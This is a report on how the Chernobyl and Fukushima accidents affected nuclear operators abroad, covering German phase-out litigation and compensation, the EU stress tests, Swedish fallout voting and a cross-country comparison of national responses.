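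In Britain, nuclear power's competitor was coal. The miners' unions had lost a long strike in 1985, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less. Unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs), so Makarin and colleagues could compare MPs sponsored by the mining unions with other MPs. After Chernobyl, each mining-sponsored MP made 0.128 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs, or about one extra speech every eight months. This was a large increase, since the average MP made one every four years. Mining-sponsored MPs did not start to talk more about health or nuclear weapons, and MPs sponsored by other unions did not become more anti-nuclear.

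The speeches may have had less to do with Chernobyl than this suggests. Only 10% of the anti-nuclear speeches mentioned the accident, while 43% mentioned coal, and the increase began in 1987, when an election was approaching. MPs representing miners had good reason to attack nuclear power, a competitor to coal, as pits closed, and the coming privatisation of the electricity industry gave them another. The speeches also decided nothing directly, because Parliament left nuclear questions to a central board and hardly ever voted on them.

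The 2023 abstract adds that the slowdown in democracies was worse where fossil-fuel reserves were large. The lobbying theory could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a country with plenty of its own coal or gas needs nuclear power less. Csereklyei found that dependence on imported energy encourages construction, and that Chernobyl's effect wore off in China, India and South Korea and never appeared in Japan. Publicity probably mattered too. A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), reports that the disaster received more news coverage in Britain and the United States than in the Soviet Union and China.

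The American votes are good evidence that rivals can use a foreign accident, but they do not establish that lobbying caused the decline in construction, which in the United States had started years before.

### Contamination or fear

Chernobyl differed from most industrial accidents because its fallout landed in other countries. If voters turned against nuclear power only where fallout landed, an accident that contaminates no other country should not hurt foreign operators. Sweden offers a way to check this, because contamination there depended largely on where it happened to rain in the days after the explosion. The country received about 5% of the caesium-137 released, and almost all of it came down with the rain.

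*The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared aerial measurements of caesium with votes for Sweden's Green Party, which opposed nuclear power. Between the 1985 and 1988 elections, the party rose from 1.5% to 5.5% of the national vote and entered parliament for the first time. It gained about 0.6 percentage points more in heavily contaminated municipalities than elsewhere, after allowing for differences such as income, education and votes in the 1980 nuclear referendum. Municipalities that received any fallout gave it about 0.15 points more than those that received none.

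The comparison is convincing. Mehic found no such difference between the 1982 and 1985 elections, before the accident, and when he used rainfall to predict contamination, the estimated effect of each unit of fallout roughly doubled. In surveys from 1987 to 1995, support for nuclear power was also about 2.5 points lower in places with fallout. That difference then faded, as did most of the extra Green vote.

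Contamination therefore changed some votes, but not many. Even if all of Sweden had been as contaminated as the worst-hit places, that would explain only 0.6 points of the party's 4-point rise, or perhaps twice as much using the rainfall estimates. The rest of the rise occurred in clean and contaminated places alike, so comparing places cannot explain it. Possible causes include fear of nuclear power after Chernobyl and the mass death of seals along the west coast in 1988, which many people wrongly blamed on pollution and which helped make that year's vote the "environment election".

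Comparisons between countries also suggest that contamination was not the main factor. Csereklyei checked whether the effect on construction lasted longer in countries whose capitals are closer to Chernobyl and found no pattern. She finds some of the longest effects in Canada, Mexico and South Africa, which are all very far away, though her estimates for single countries are not very reliable. The Kennan Institute, an American centre for research on Russia and its neighbours, observes that countries near Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it than those further away. Ukraine itself still gets more than half its electricity from nuclear plants.

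Fear did not always close plants. In Finland, the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% just after the accident, and construction stopped. In Sweden, an anti-nuclear party entered parliament, but the operators kept their reactors running.

### Older plants

Most democracies kept their existing reactors running and built few new ones, so their reactors grew old. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to reactors in other countries. Owners in democracies ran many reactors past their planned retirement dates. Companies that already had plants could therefore keep earning from them, while most of the loss fell on companies that hoped to build plants and on their suppliers.

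This may have left operators more exposed to one another's accidents. The researchers used records of incidents since 1950 to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and design, and calculated that risk rose faster in democracies than elsewhere. This is a prediction, not a count of actual accidents, but the reasoning is sound. Newer designs can cool themselves for a time without power or human help, and fewer of them replaced the old ones. If a reaction to one accident keeps old reactors in service longer, it can make the next accident more likely.

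The public may also have been harmed by breathing pollution from the coal and gas plants that ran instead. The study's estimate is 318 million years of life lost worldwide, raised to 380 million in the 2025 abstract. The lower figure is the health benefit of one plant multiplied by the 389 missing reactors, so it is no more certain than that reactor count.

### What governments agreed

Governments responded to Chernobyl with treaties as well as restrictions. In September 1986, five months after the accident, states adopted two conventions through the IAEA. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to tell others about an accident that could affect them. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency commits states to help one another respond.

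These conventions dealt with what the Soviet government had done wrong after the explosion. If Moscow had reported the accident as they require, Sweden would have known where the radioactivity came from and would not have spent a morning suspecting its own plant at Forsmark. But a duty to report accidents does not prevent them, and neither treaty would have made anyone correct the control rods at Chernobyl.

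The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety aims to prevent accidents through rules on licences and regulators. Each member state reports on its progress and answers questions from the others at regular review meetings. The treaty sets no penalty for a poor report.

All three treaties are agreements between states, so their rules apply to a plant only if its own government puts them into national law and enforces them. That is least likely where the regulator is weak, as it was in the Soviet Union. The treaties also gave operators no right to inspect plants in other countries or see their records of faults. An Italian or Finnish operator that wanted to know whether a reactor abroad might put it out of business still needed that reactor's owner to let it in. Operators tried to arrange such access among themselves when they founded WANO in 1989.

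## Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima

After Chernobyl, most democracies kept the reactors they had and built few new ones. Germany reacted more harshly to Fukushima. Eight of its 17 reactors produced no more electricity after March 2011, and the last three closed in April 2023. The operators sued, and the courts had to decide what the state owed companies that had played no part in the accident. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the size of the operators' loss depends on what would have happened without Fukushima.

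### From allowances to closing dates

Germans had protested at nuclear building sites since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl added to public concern. In 1998 the Social Democrats (SPD) formed a government with the Greens. Their coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a complete phase-out, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020).

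The law that followed in 2002 gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, rather than a closing date. The allowance was based on a standard working life of 32 years, and the plant had to close once it had used this up. Owners could transfer allowances between plants. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) puts the total at about 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), roughly what one plant would produce in 262 years. The allowances were a form of compensation for owners, whose right to run a plant had until then had no time limit. They gave owners enough time to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit.

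After the 2009 election, Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian allies and the liberal Free Democrats formed a coalition that wanted to use nuclear power for longer, as a "bridging technology". On 28 October 2010 parliament voted to let the plants generate another 1,804 TWh, almost twice what remained of their 2002 allowance and enough to run each plant for an average of 12 more years. The extension took effect on 14 December 2010, and the tsunami hit Fukushima Daiichi 87 days later.

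On 14 March 2011, three days into the accident, Merkel's government announced a moratorium temporarily barring the seven oldest reactors and a newer one at Krümmel, near Hamburg, from operating. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that 250,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power in the following weeks. In mid-May the Reactor Safety Commission delivered its largely favourable report on the German plants. The ethics commission, whose members included politicians, scholars and church leaders, still recommended on 30 May that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel announced the phase-out the same day.

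The law of 31 July 2011 cancelled the whole extension and gave every plant a fixed closing date for the first time. Eight reactors lost the right to produce electricity when it took effect on 6 August. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) lists them as Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1 and Unterweser. One reactor closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more closed at the end of 2021. The last three, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close by the end of 2022, but the government kept them running for one more winter after Russia cut off gas supplies to Germany.

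### What the Constitutional Court decided

Three of the four big utilities, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the 2011 law violated their right to property. The fourth, EnBW, belonged mostly to public bodies in the state of Baden-Württemberg, and companies under German state control cannot claim basic rights against the state. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, but the court made an exception for it, partly because the company would otherwise have had no protection in Germany against a law aimed at its property.

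On 6 December 2016, the court rejected the argument that Germany had expropriated the utilities, which would have made compensation compulsory. Expropriation means that the state takes property for itself or for somebody else. The utilities still owned their plants, and nobody had acquired anything from them. The law had only restricted how they could use their property. German law requires compensation for such restrictions only in exceptional cases, where the burden on the owner would otherwise be out of proportion to the public benefit.

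When the court weighs such a burden, it considers how far the owner is responsible for the reasons behind the restriction. This should have helped companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima. But the court also held that lawmakers have more freedom to restrict nuclear plants than most other businesses, because the plants supply the population with energy, could do extreme harm, and produce waste that nobody has solved the problem of handling.

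The utilities' biggest loss was the 2010 extension, which the court allowed the government to cancel without compensation. The court acknowledged that 12 years' output per plant was a very large amount. But it reasoned that the owners had done nothing to earn the extra allowances, which came from an energy policy decision, and had held them too briefly to rebuild their businesses around them. Closing the plants 12 years earlier also spared the public the risk of running them for that time.

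The companies replied that the government had contradicted itself by accepting the remaining risk in late 2010 and rejecting it a few months later, with no important new findings about German plants. The court agreed that Fukushima had probably revealed no new dangers in Germany, and noted that lawmakers had not claimed otherwise, referring only to a "reassessment" of the risks. It ruled that this was enough, because whether to permit such a risky technology is a political decision that may depend on public acceptance. The court held that lawmakers may respond to increased fear, and may even give weight to "events that only change the public's awareness of such risks".

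The ruling is a clear legal example of an accident in one country harming operators in another, because the court upheld a loss that German operators suffered through Germany's reaction to an accident in Japan.

However, the court said that a wish to follow changing public values often does not justify a sudden change of policy that destroys protected investments. Fear was a sufficient reason here because the law also reduced a real risk, and because nuclear accidents are extremely unlikely but can do enormous damage. People can reasonably disagree about how much of that kind of risk to accept, and experts cannot settle the question. The ruling also permits a phase-out without requiring one, so it would not have stopped Merkel from keeping the plants open.

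The companies won on two other points. Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use all their allowances from 2002 because the new closing dates came too early. The court put Vattenfall's shortfall at about 46 TWh, or two-thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010, and RWE's at 36 to 42 TWh. These allowances had much stronger protection than the 2010 ones because the companies had received them in exchange for giving up the right to run the plants indefinitely. E.ON and EnBW had more time than they needed to use theirs, and the government could not justify the difference.

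Krümmel was the main reason for Vattenfall's shortfall and led to one of the strongest claims for compensation, even though it had been out of service for some time by March 2011. The reactor had started up in 1984 and lost its right to operate after 27 years, well short of the standard 32. Its owners said they had planned to restart it at the end of 2011. Reactors of its type had reported more incidents than others, but nobody gave the court evidence of a current safety fault at Krümmel itself.

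The court also required compensation for some wasted investments. Owners who had invested in their plants because of the extension were entitled to rely on it from 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for it, until 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. The court left the 2011 law in force and gave parliament until June 2018 to correct it.

### What the companies claimed and what they got

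The moratorium led to separate lawsuits. State governments had issued the orders on instructions from Berlin, and a court in Kassel found that the one for Biblis had been issued without the required hearing and justification. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*, E.ON then demanded €380 million for the three months, EnBW €260 million and RWE €235 million. EnBW lost its case in Bonn in April 2016. Unlike RWE, it had not challenged the order in court, and the judges held that it could not ask for damages afterwards.

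Much more money was at stake in the challenge to the 2011 law. Clean Energy Wire estimated before the judgment that the utilities could claim over €15 billion if they won. Vattenfall, as a foreign company, was also seeking almost €4.7 billion from Germany before an international investment tribunal.

Parliament tried to comply with the judgment in 2018, but the Constitutional Court found that attempt inadequate in 2020. In 2021 the government and the four utilities settled for about €2.428 billion. According to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*, the money covered lost investments and electricity the utilities could no longer produce, and in return they dropped every lawsuit over the phase-out. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, leaving only about €120 million for EnBW and E.ON, so the state paid mainly for the 2002 allowances.

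The settlement allows a very rough estimate of the cancelled extension's value. Vattenfall and RWE had lost between 81 and 88 TWh of their 2002 allowances, so the total payment comes to nearly €30 per megawatt-hour. At that price, 1,804 TWh would be worth about €50 billion. This is not a forecast of lost profit, because the owners would have earned the money over decades, would have had to spend heavily on old plants, and could not have known future electricity prices, which fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2017. Even if the extension was worth only a fifth as much, the companies received less than a quarter of its value.

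The four utilities also recovered some of the loss through their coal and gas plants, which earned more when nuclear plants closed. Jarvis and colleagues found that the phase-out raised electricity prices above what they would otherwise have been, which increased the profits of most electricity producers. A company that owned only reactors would have lost more from the same law.

### Did Fukushima cause the exit?

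Many accounts treat the German phase-out as a direct result of Fukushima. But the 2002 law already required every plant to close eventually, and Jarvis and colleagues describe the decision of 2011 as a return to a version of that plan. The Constitutional Court's figures for the eight reactors that closed first show how much difference the choice of comparison makes:

| Reactor | Unused 2002 allowance in August 2011 (TWh) | Years of output at 10 TWh a year |
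|---|---|---|
| Neckarwestheim 1 | None | 0 |
| Isar 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Biblis A | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Biblis B | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Philippsburg 1 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Brunsbüttel | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Unterweser | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Krümmel | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The court used 10 TWh as an average plant's yearly output, and the smaller reactors on the list would have made their allowances last somewhat longer. Without the extension, seven of the eight would still have had to close within a year or two unless their owners transferred allowances from other plants. RWE, for example, still held 99 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich, which had shut permanently before the 2002 law. But the court heard that Biblis A would have closed by mid-2011 without the extension.

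The law passed after Fukushima allowed operators to generate about 85 TWh less electricity than the 2002 law had, a reduction of 3%. The reduction was about twenty times that amount when compared with the law in force on the day of the tsunami.

The larger figure better measures the accident's effect in 2011. The coalition that granted the extension in the autumn cancelled it the following summer, and nothing else that happened in between could explain the reversal. The lawmakers gave the events in Japan as their reason. The accident's longer-term effect is less certain, because the extension might not have survived without it. The parties that had passed the 2002 law opposed the extension, and its constitutionality was in dispute because the government had not obtained the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. A later government could have shortened the extension,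 or a court could have struck it down.

Some critics attribute the decision to electoral politics. Baden-Württemberg, where EnBW is based, held an election on 27 March 2011, 13 days after Merkel announced the moratorium. The CDU had governed the state since 1953 but lost to a coalition led by the Greens, who roughly doubled their share of the vote.

The approaching election may well explain the haste of the moratorium and the legal errors that RWE relied on when it challenged the moratorium in Kassel. But Fukushima was still a cause, because the accident made nuclear power the dominant issue in the last weeks of the campaign and influenced the government partly through fear of losing votes. The election also cannot fully explain the permanent closures, since the CDU had already lost it when parliament passed the law.

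A foreign accident does not have this effect everywhere. Britain, for example, closed no reactors in response to Fukushima. Germany had an experienced anti-nuclear movement, a strong Green party and an earlier law that provided a model for closing the plants. The government had resisted all three, and the accident gave it a reason to give in.

Germany's 2002 phase-out plan already pointed to an end around 2022, so the accident may not have changed the final date by much. After Fukushima, the government cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors immediately and replaced flexible allowances with fixed dates. The accident probably also made the exit more durable. The centre-left had adopted the 2002 plan against the opposition of the CDU, which could reverse the policy when it returned to power, whereas the 2011 phase-out law was the CDU's own. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in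 which more than 81% of people in Germany supported the phase-out.

### The cost to the public

The phase-out also harmed the public, mainly through air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output, then used it to predict how much each German power plant would have produced every hour with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity.

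Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in a 2020 working paper that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. In the published version (2022), they reduced this to between €3 billion and €8 billion. In both versions, most of the cost comes from early deaths from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels. The benefits of the phase-out are a lower risk of an accident and less nuclear waste. The researchers conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably to think these benefits were worth the cost.

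The fall from $12 billion shows how much the result depends on the method, but even €3 billion a year is more than the utilities received in total. The conclusion that coal did more harm than the reactors would have done is probably right, because coal pollution kills people every year and a severe nuclear accident is very unlikely in any one country. How much of this cost to attribute to Fukushima is less clear. The study compares the closures with a Germany that had no phase-out at all, but most of the reactors that closed in 2011 were already close to their limits under the 2002 law. Much of the estimated cost therefore results from Germany's decision, first made nine years before the accident, to give up nuclear power before coal.

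### German policy in 2026

The CDU now regrets the phase-out but has not reversed it. Before the 2025 election it proposed restarting some of the closed reactors, but the plan is not in its coalition agreement with the SPD (Brussels Signal, 2026). In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a "serious strategic mistake", according to Foro Nuclear, a Spanish industry association. In March he said it was irreversible.

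Merz does not have the votes to change the law. The SPD opposes a return to nuclear power, and DW, Germany's international broadcaster, points out that the conservatives would need the support of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which he refuses to work with. The AfD is among the strongest advocates of restarting reactors, while the Greens remain firmly against it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The SPD environment minister, Carsten Schneider, still defends the phase-out, saying in the Federal Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026) that it has made Germany a much safer place.

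A restart may still be technically possible. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers asked the government to stop dismantling the reactors and change the law. World Nuclear News reports that they relied on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia. The study concluded that Germany could modernise and restart up to 14 reactors. Both organisations favour a restart, and the estimate is optimistic because workers have been dismantling some of the plants for years. The managers conceded that the present operators have no interest in running the reactors again under current conditions.

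The government has considered two other nuclear projects, neither of which would reopen a closed plant. ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that experts in the economy ministry apparently doubt that small modular reactors, compact units that manufacturers hope to build in series, are ready for the market. The state also wants a stake in Urenco, a uranium enrichment company partly owned by E.ON and RWE, which no longer need it. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) suggests that the government's motives are partly military.

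Even a parliament more favourable to nuclear power might struggle to find an operator. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, who used to manage an energy company, said in 2025 that she did not expect firms to invest on their own initiative, because they doubt that a decision in favour of nuclear power would last beyond a single legislative period (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*). The 2010 extension lasted less than one legislative period. Under the 2016 judgment, an operator that refitted a reactor and then lost its permission again might recover what it had spent, but could not count on compensation for lost profits.

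## The European stress tests after Fukushima

Most European governments responded to Fukushima by re-examining their plants rather than closing them. On 24 and 25 March 2011, ten days after Germany announced its moratorium, the leaders of the European Union (EU) asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. The review, which became known as the stress tests, required operators to work out how their plants would cope with events worse than those they were designed for.

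### A voluntary exercise

The EU could not order an operator to take part. Under the treaty that set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, operators and their national regulators are responsible for safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws but cannot take over that responsibility. According to the Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), operators and regulators took part voluntarily. All fourteen EU countries with working plants joined, as did Lithuania, which was decommissioning its two reactors, and neighbouring Switzerland and Ukraine. EU leaders had just called for the review, so it would have been awkward for their governments to refuse.

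The Commission designed the tests with the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), an advisory body of senior national officials. A meeting on 12 May ended without agreement, apparently over whether to include man-made events such as terrorist attacks, according to World Nuclear News' *European stress tests still to be finalised*. The members settled the matter later that month by assigning terrorism to a separate group of security experts, which compared countries' methods and did not look at individual plants.

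The safety tests covered three topics:

1. Earthquakes, floods and extreme weather.
2. Loss of electric power, loss of the sea, river or other "heat sink" that carries away a reactor's heat, or both at once.
3. Severe accident management, meaning the equipment and procedures for limiting the damage once an accident is out of control.

For the second topic, operators had to assume that the power or cooling had failed, whatever the cause, and say what would happen next, so plants far from any coast were not exempt.

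### From the operator to the peer reviewers

Operators started the stress tests in June 2011 and submitted their final reports by 31 October. National regulators then reviewed the reports, imposed extra requirements where they saw fit, and sent their own reports to the Commission by the end of the year.

The international peer review ran for the first four months of 2012. According to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries, most of them experienced regulators, read the national reports and sent in over 2,000 questions. In February they met for two weeks in Luxembourg, where each country had to present its results and answer questions. Teams of eight then spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant. The national regulator could comment on the team's report, but the team made the final decision on its content.

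European regulators scrutinized one another much more in the stress tests than they were used to, but the tests started with the operators' assessments of their own plants. The reviewers worked mainly from the national reports, and their teams visited only 23 sites.

### A generator for every French reactor

France's nuclear regulator, ASN, acted before the European agreement. Its *Specifications for the complementary safety assessment of nuclear installations* (2011), dated 3 May in the French version, required operators to reassess the risks of flooding, earthquakes, and loss of power and cooling. Électricité de France (EDF) therefore had to consider what would happen if a reactor lost both its outside power supply and its normal backup, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi.

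ASN reviewed EDF's assessment, and the European reviewers examined ASN's report. On 26 June 2012 ASN issued requirements to make the plants more robust against extreme events, and that December it included them in a national action plan. Regulators from other countries reviewed the plan in April 2013. According to ASN, they considered both its content and its deadlines ambitious.

As a result, EDF added a backup generator to each of the 56 French reactors still in service and created a rapid intervention force to help a plant in an emergency. Although ASN had been praised for its ambition, it took almost ten years to get from the first question to its closing report on the plan, published in April 2021 (ASN, 2021).

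### What the tests found

The Commission published its conclusions on 4 October 2012. National regulators had found no technical reason to shut down any plant in Europe. The Commission had no power to make that judgment itself, so the finding came from the same authorities that had allowed the plants to run. But practically every plant needed improvements, and the tests had identified hundreds.

A list of questions and answers that the Commission issued the same day, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), gives the number of reactors with each shortcoming:

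| Shortcoming | Reactors, out of 145 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake instruments missing or in need of improvement | 121 | 83% |
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive general devastation | 81 | 56% |
| Severe accident guidelines missing or incomplete | 79 | 54% |
| Flood risk not calculated over 10,000 years | 62 | 43% |
| Earthquake risk not calculated over 10,000 years | 54 | 37% |
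| No passive protection against hydrogen explosions | 40 | 28% |
| No filtered vents for the containment | 32 | 22% |
| No backup emergency control room | 24 | 17% |
| An hour or less to restore safety functions after a total loss of power | 5 | 3% |

According to the Commission's main document, only 10 reactors had no earthquake instruments at all, so the largest number is one of the least alarming. The smallest number is the most serious, because staff at those reactors would have had very little time to prevent the fuel from overheating. The main document gives that number as four, not five.

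The two documents also count reactors differently. The figure of 145 covers every EU reactor in the tests, and 132 covers those still operating in October 2012. The other 13 include the eight that Germany had closed and the two in Lithuania. All the percentages in the table therefore include some reactors that no longer produced electricity.

The Commission expected the improvements to cost between €30 million and €200 million for each of the 132 reactors, or roughly €10 billion to €25 billion in total. Those totals imply an average of about €76 million to €189 million per reactor. At those averages EDF, which then had 58 reactors, would have paid between €4.4 billion and €11 billion. The estimate is rough because the Commission took its figures from the French regulator and applied them to plants of other designs, in countries that had not yet written their action plans.

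### The regulators object

Some of the regulators who had carried out the tests criticised the Commission's document on the results. According to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement*, ASN complained that national regulators had played no part in preparing the document and that it did not know what method the Commission had used or who had been involved. Mike Weightman, the UK's chief nuclear inspector, said the document did not reflect the evidence from the tests or the conclusions of ENSREG. He added pointedly that regulators should be separate from anyone who promotes or uses nuclear energy.

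ASN's complaint about substance is weaker than its complaint about procedure. ASN said the Commission had left out accidents involving several reactors at one site and the need for rapid outside help. The published document mentions both, though neither is in the annex of main recommendations.

The argument was mostly about who should judge the plants. ENSREG had reported "an overall consistency across Europe" in how countries identified weaknesses and possible improvements. The Commission's key finding on the legal framework was that there was no consistent approach to regulation. The statements are compatible, but each suited the body that made it, because the Commission wanted stronger EU law and the regulators wanted to keep their independence.

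### Too narrow or too lenient?

Environmental campaigners thought the tests were too lenient on the industry. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Tests* (2012) argues that operators should be allowed to rule out an accident only if it is physically impossible, not because they calculate that it is very unlikely. Fukushima is a good reason to distrust such calculations. But few plants of any kind could meet Greenpeace's standard if regulators took it literally, and the tests already moved towards it by assuming a loss of power, whatever the cause.

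The more convincing criticism is that the tests did not cover emergency planning outside the plant, so European operators could pass every part without anyone checking whether people living nearby could be evacuated. Campaign groups asked for such planning to be included, and ENSREG acknowledged strong public demand for it. Evacuation was one of the Fukushima accident's largest effects on the public, and the Commission counted 111 reactors with more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

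Other critics objected to spending the money at all. Kathleen Van Brempt, a socialist member of the European Parliament, wanted to invest it in sustainable energy instead of "an aging and life-threatening technology" (Casert, *Report says EU nuclear plants need better safety*, 2012). This is an argument for phasing out nuclear power regardless of the test results.

### The 2014 directive

The stress tests were voluntary, but they led to binding law. In July 2014 EU governments adopted *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom*, which amended a 2009 nuclear safety law and strengthened the independence of national regulators.

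The directive's objective for all plants is to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid radioactive releases that leave no time to protect the public or are so large that protective measures cannot be limited to a particular area or period. Plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014 must meet this objective in full. For older plants, whose safety operators must reassess at least every ten years, it is only a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements, according to the text on EU Monitor. That phrase leaves national regulators a good deal of room to decide that an improvement would cost too much.

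The directive also requires countries to examine one technical topic at their plants at least every six years and submit the results to peer review by other countries' regulators. The first review, in 2017 and 2018, covered ageing. The second, in 2023 and 2024, covered fire protection and involved 22 countries.

Two sentences in the directive's preamble seem to respond to the 2012 dispute. They state that the summary of a peer review should not rank plants by safety, and that the Commission should, where practicable, tell governments when it intends to use the results in its own policy documents.

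### How much the operators built

The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements in place by 2015. In November 2015, ENSREG reported delays in several countries. Greenpeace also complained that year that several countries had failed to carry out crucial measures against earthquakes, floods and hydrogen explosions.

Countries eventually did most of the work. Euratom's *Implementation of the obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports that by early 2022 nine EU countries had completed their action plans, and five others had 13 unfinished actions between them. But some countries have kept the public poorly informed. Greenpeace (2021) found that some had published no updates to their plans since 2015.

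The regulators' association, WENRA (2023), compared ten requirements for severe accidents across its members and found that most countries had met them. The exceptions included filtered vents, which Czechia was still building and Britain was still designing for its only pressurised water reactor. In Ukraine, the Russian occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant had stopped the work on some of its reactors. WENRA's members checked one another's written answers but did not verify them at the plants, so the findings are stronger evidence of what regulators believe than of what operators have built.

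The European Commission says that some countries still have unfinished actions, but that ENSREG plans no further summary reports after those of 2019, 2021 and 2024.

### A penalty or overdue learning?

An upgrade counts as learning if the regulator would have ordered it even without an accident. Some of the stress-test upgrades probably meet this test, because operators had to examine combinations of failures that ordinary licensing did not cover.

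Others are harder to classify. The Commission found that countries had agreed on measures to protect plants after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but that in many instances nobody had carried them out. Regulators had known about these weaknesses for decades without making operators fix them. On a strict reading of the test, Fukushima caused these costs, because knowing about the weaknesses had not been enough to make operators spend the money. But it would be odd to call the costs a penalty, since operators had saved money for years by putting off work that everyone agreed was necessary, and the accident made them pay for it sooner.

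Suppose Fukushima led a regulator to require a €100 million upgrade that it would otherwise have required ten years later. At 5% interest, the operator could have set aside €61 million and let it grow to the full amount, so the accident cost it €39 million. If the regulator would never otherwise have required the upgrade, the accident cost the operator the whole €100 million, even though the plant is now safer. WENRA found that operators had installed many of the relevant measures long before the 2014 directive, which suggests that at least some upgrades would have happened without new EU pressure. Most of the spending seems to have gone on overdue safety improvements, with a smaller loss from having to pay early.

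Careful operators also fare better under an upgrade order than under a closure order. Four countries already had emergency systems that were fully independent of the normal ones and well protected against outside events, and seven had mobile equipment such as diesel generators. Operators there had less left to buy. Germany closed its plants despite a favourable safety review. Operators who expect stress tests after the next accident have a good reason to improve their own plants early, but much less reason to spend money on other operators' plants.

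At the price implied by Germany's settlement with its utilities, the cancelled extension was worth about €50 billion, or €2.9 billion for each of the 17 reactors. Even a fifth of that amount per reactor is almost three times the Commission's highest estimate for upgrading one, which was €200 million. A reactor that produces 10 TWh a year for another ten years could recover a €200 million upgrade by earning an extra €2 per megawatt-hour, before interest. A small, old reactor that produces 3 TWh a year and has three years left would need an extra €22 per megawatt-hour to recover the same upgrade, and its owner might well close it without a government order.

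## Why some countries restricted their operators and others did not

Germany closed working reactors after Fukushima, while most other European countries with nuclear plants kept theirs and improved them. In *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Bratt (2012) sorted 35 countries that had nuclear plants or firm plans for them. By mid-2012, five had decided to phase out nuclear power or stay without it: Germany, Switzerland, Belgium, Italy and Japan itself. The other 30 kept or expanded their programmes. His lists leave out Taiwan, which began its phase-out in 2016.

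| Country | Response to Fukushima | Who paid | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Government ruled out new plants in 2011, and voters agreed in 2017 | Operators, which could not replace old reactors | Parliament has voted to lift the ban, and voters decide in February 2027 |
| Italy | Voters rejected a return to nuclear power in June 2011 | Companies that hoped to build, as no plant was running | A new law prepares rules for reactors but authorises none |
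| Belgium | Government confirmed an earlier phase-out in December 2011 | Electrabel, a subsidiary of the French company Engie | Parliament has repealed the phase-out, and two of seven reactors still run |
| Taiwan | Phase-out from 2016 | Taipower, a state company | Voters have backed ending the phase-out, but no reactor is running |
| Britain | Safety review, no closures | Operators, for modest improvements | Supports new plants |
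| France | Stress tests and upgrades | EDF | Supports new plants |
| United States | Safety review, then approval of four new reactors in early 2012 | Operators, for upgrades | Supports new plants |
| China | Temporary halt to approvals of new plants | State companies, through delay | Largest building programme in the world |
| Russia | No restriction | Nobody, beyond safety checks | Still building at home and abroad |

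Germany shut running reactors within days of the Fukushima accident, but Switzerland, Belgium and Taiwan let theirs run for years, so their operators mostly lost future earnings. The countries that carried on with nuclear power have since become more ambitious. According to Swissinfo's *Why climate change and wars are reviving interest in nuclear energy* (July 2025), about thirty countries, including Britain, France and the United States, have committed to tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. China expects to open 76 more plants within 15 years.

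### Dependence, ownership and alternatives

One might expect governments to spare an industry they cannot do without. Bratt tested this idea and several others by comparing averages for his two groups:

| Measure | 5 phase-out countries | 30 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity from nuclear power, 2011 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| Reactors operating | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Reactors under construction | 0.4 | 1.9 |
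| Public support for nuclear power, May 2011 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Freedom score (1 is freest, 7 least free) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

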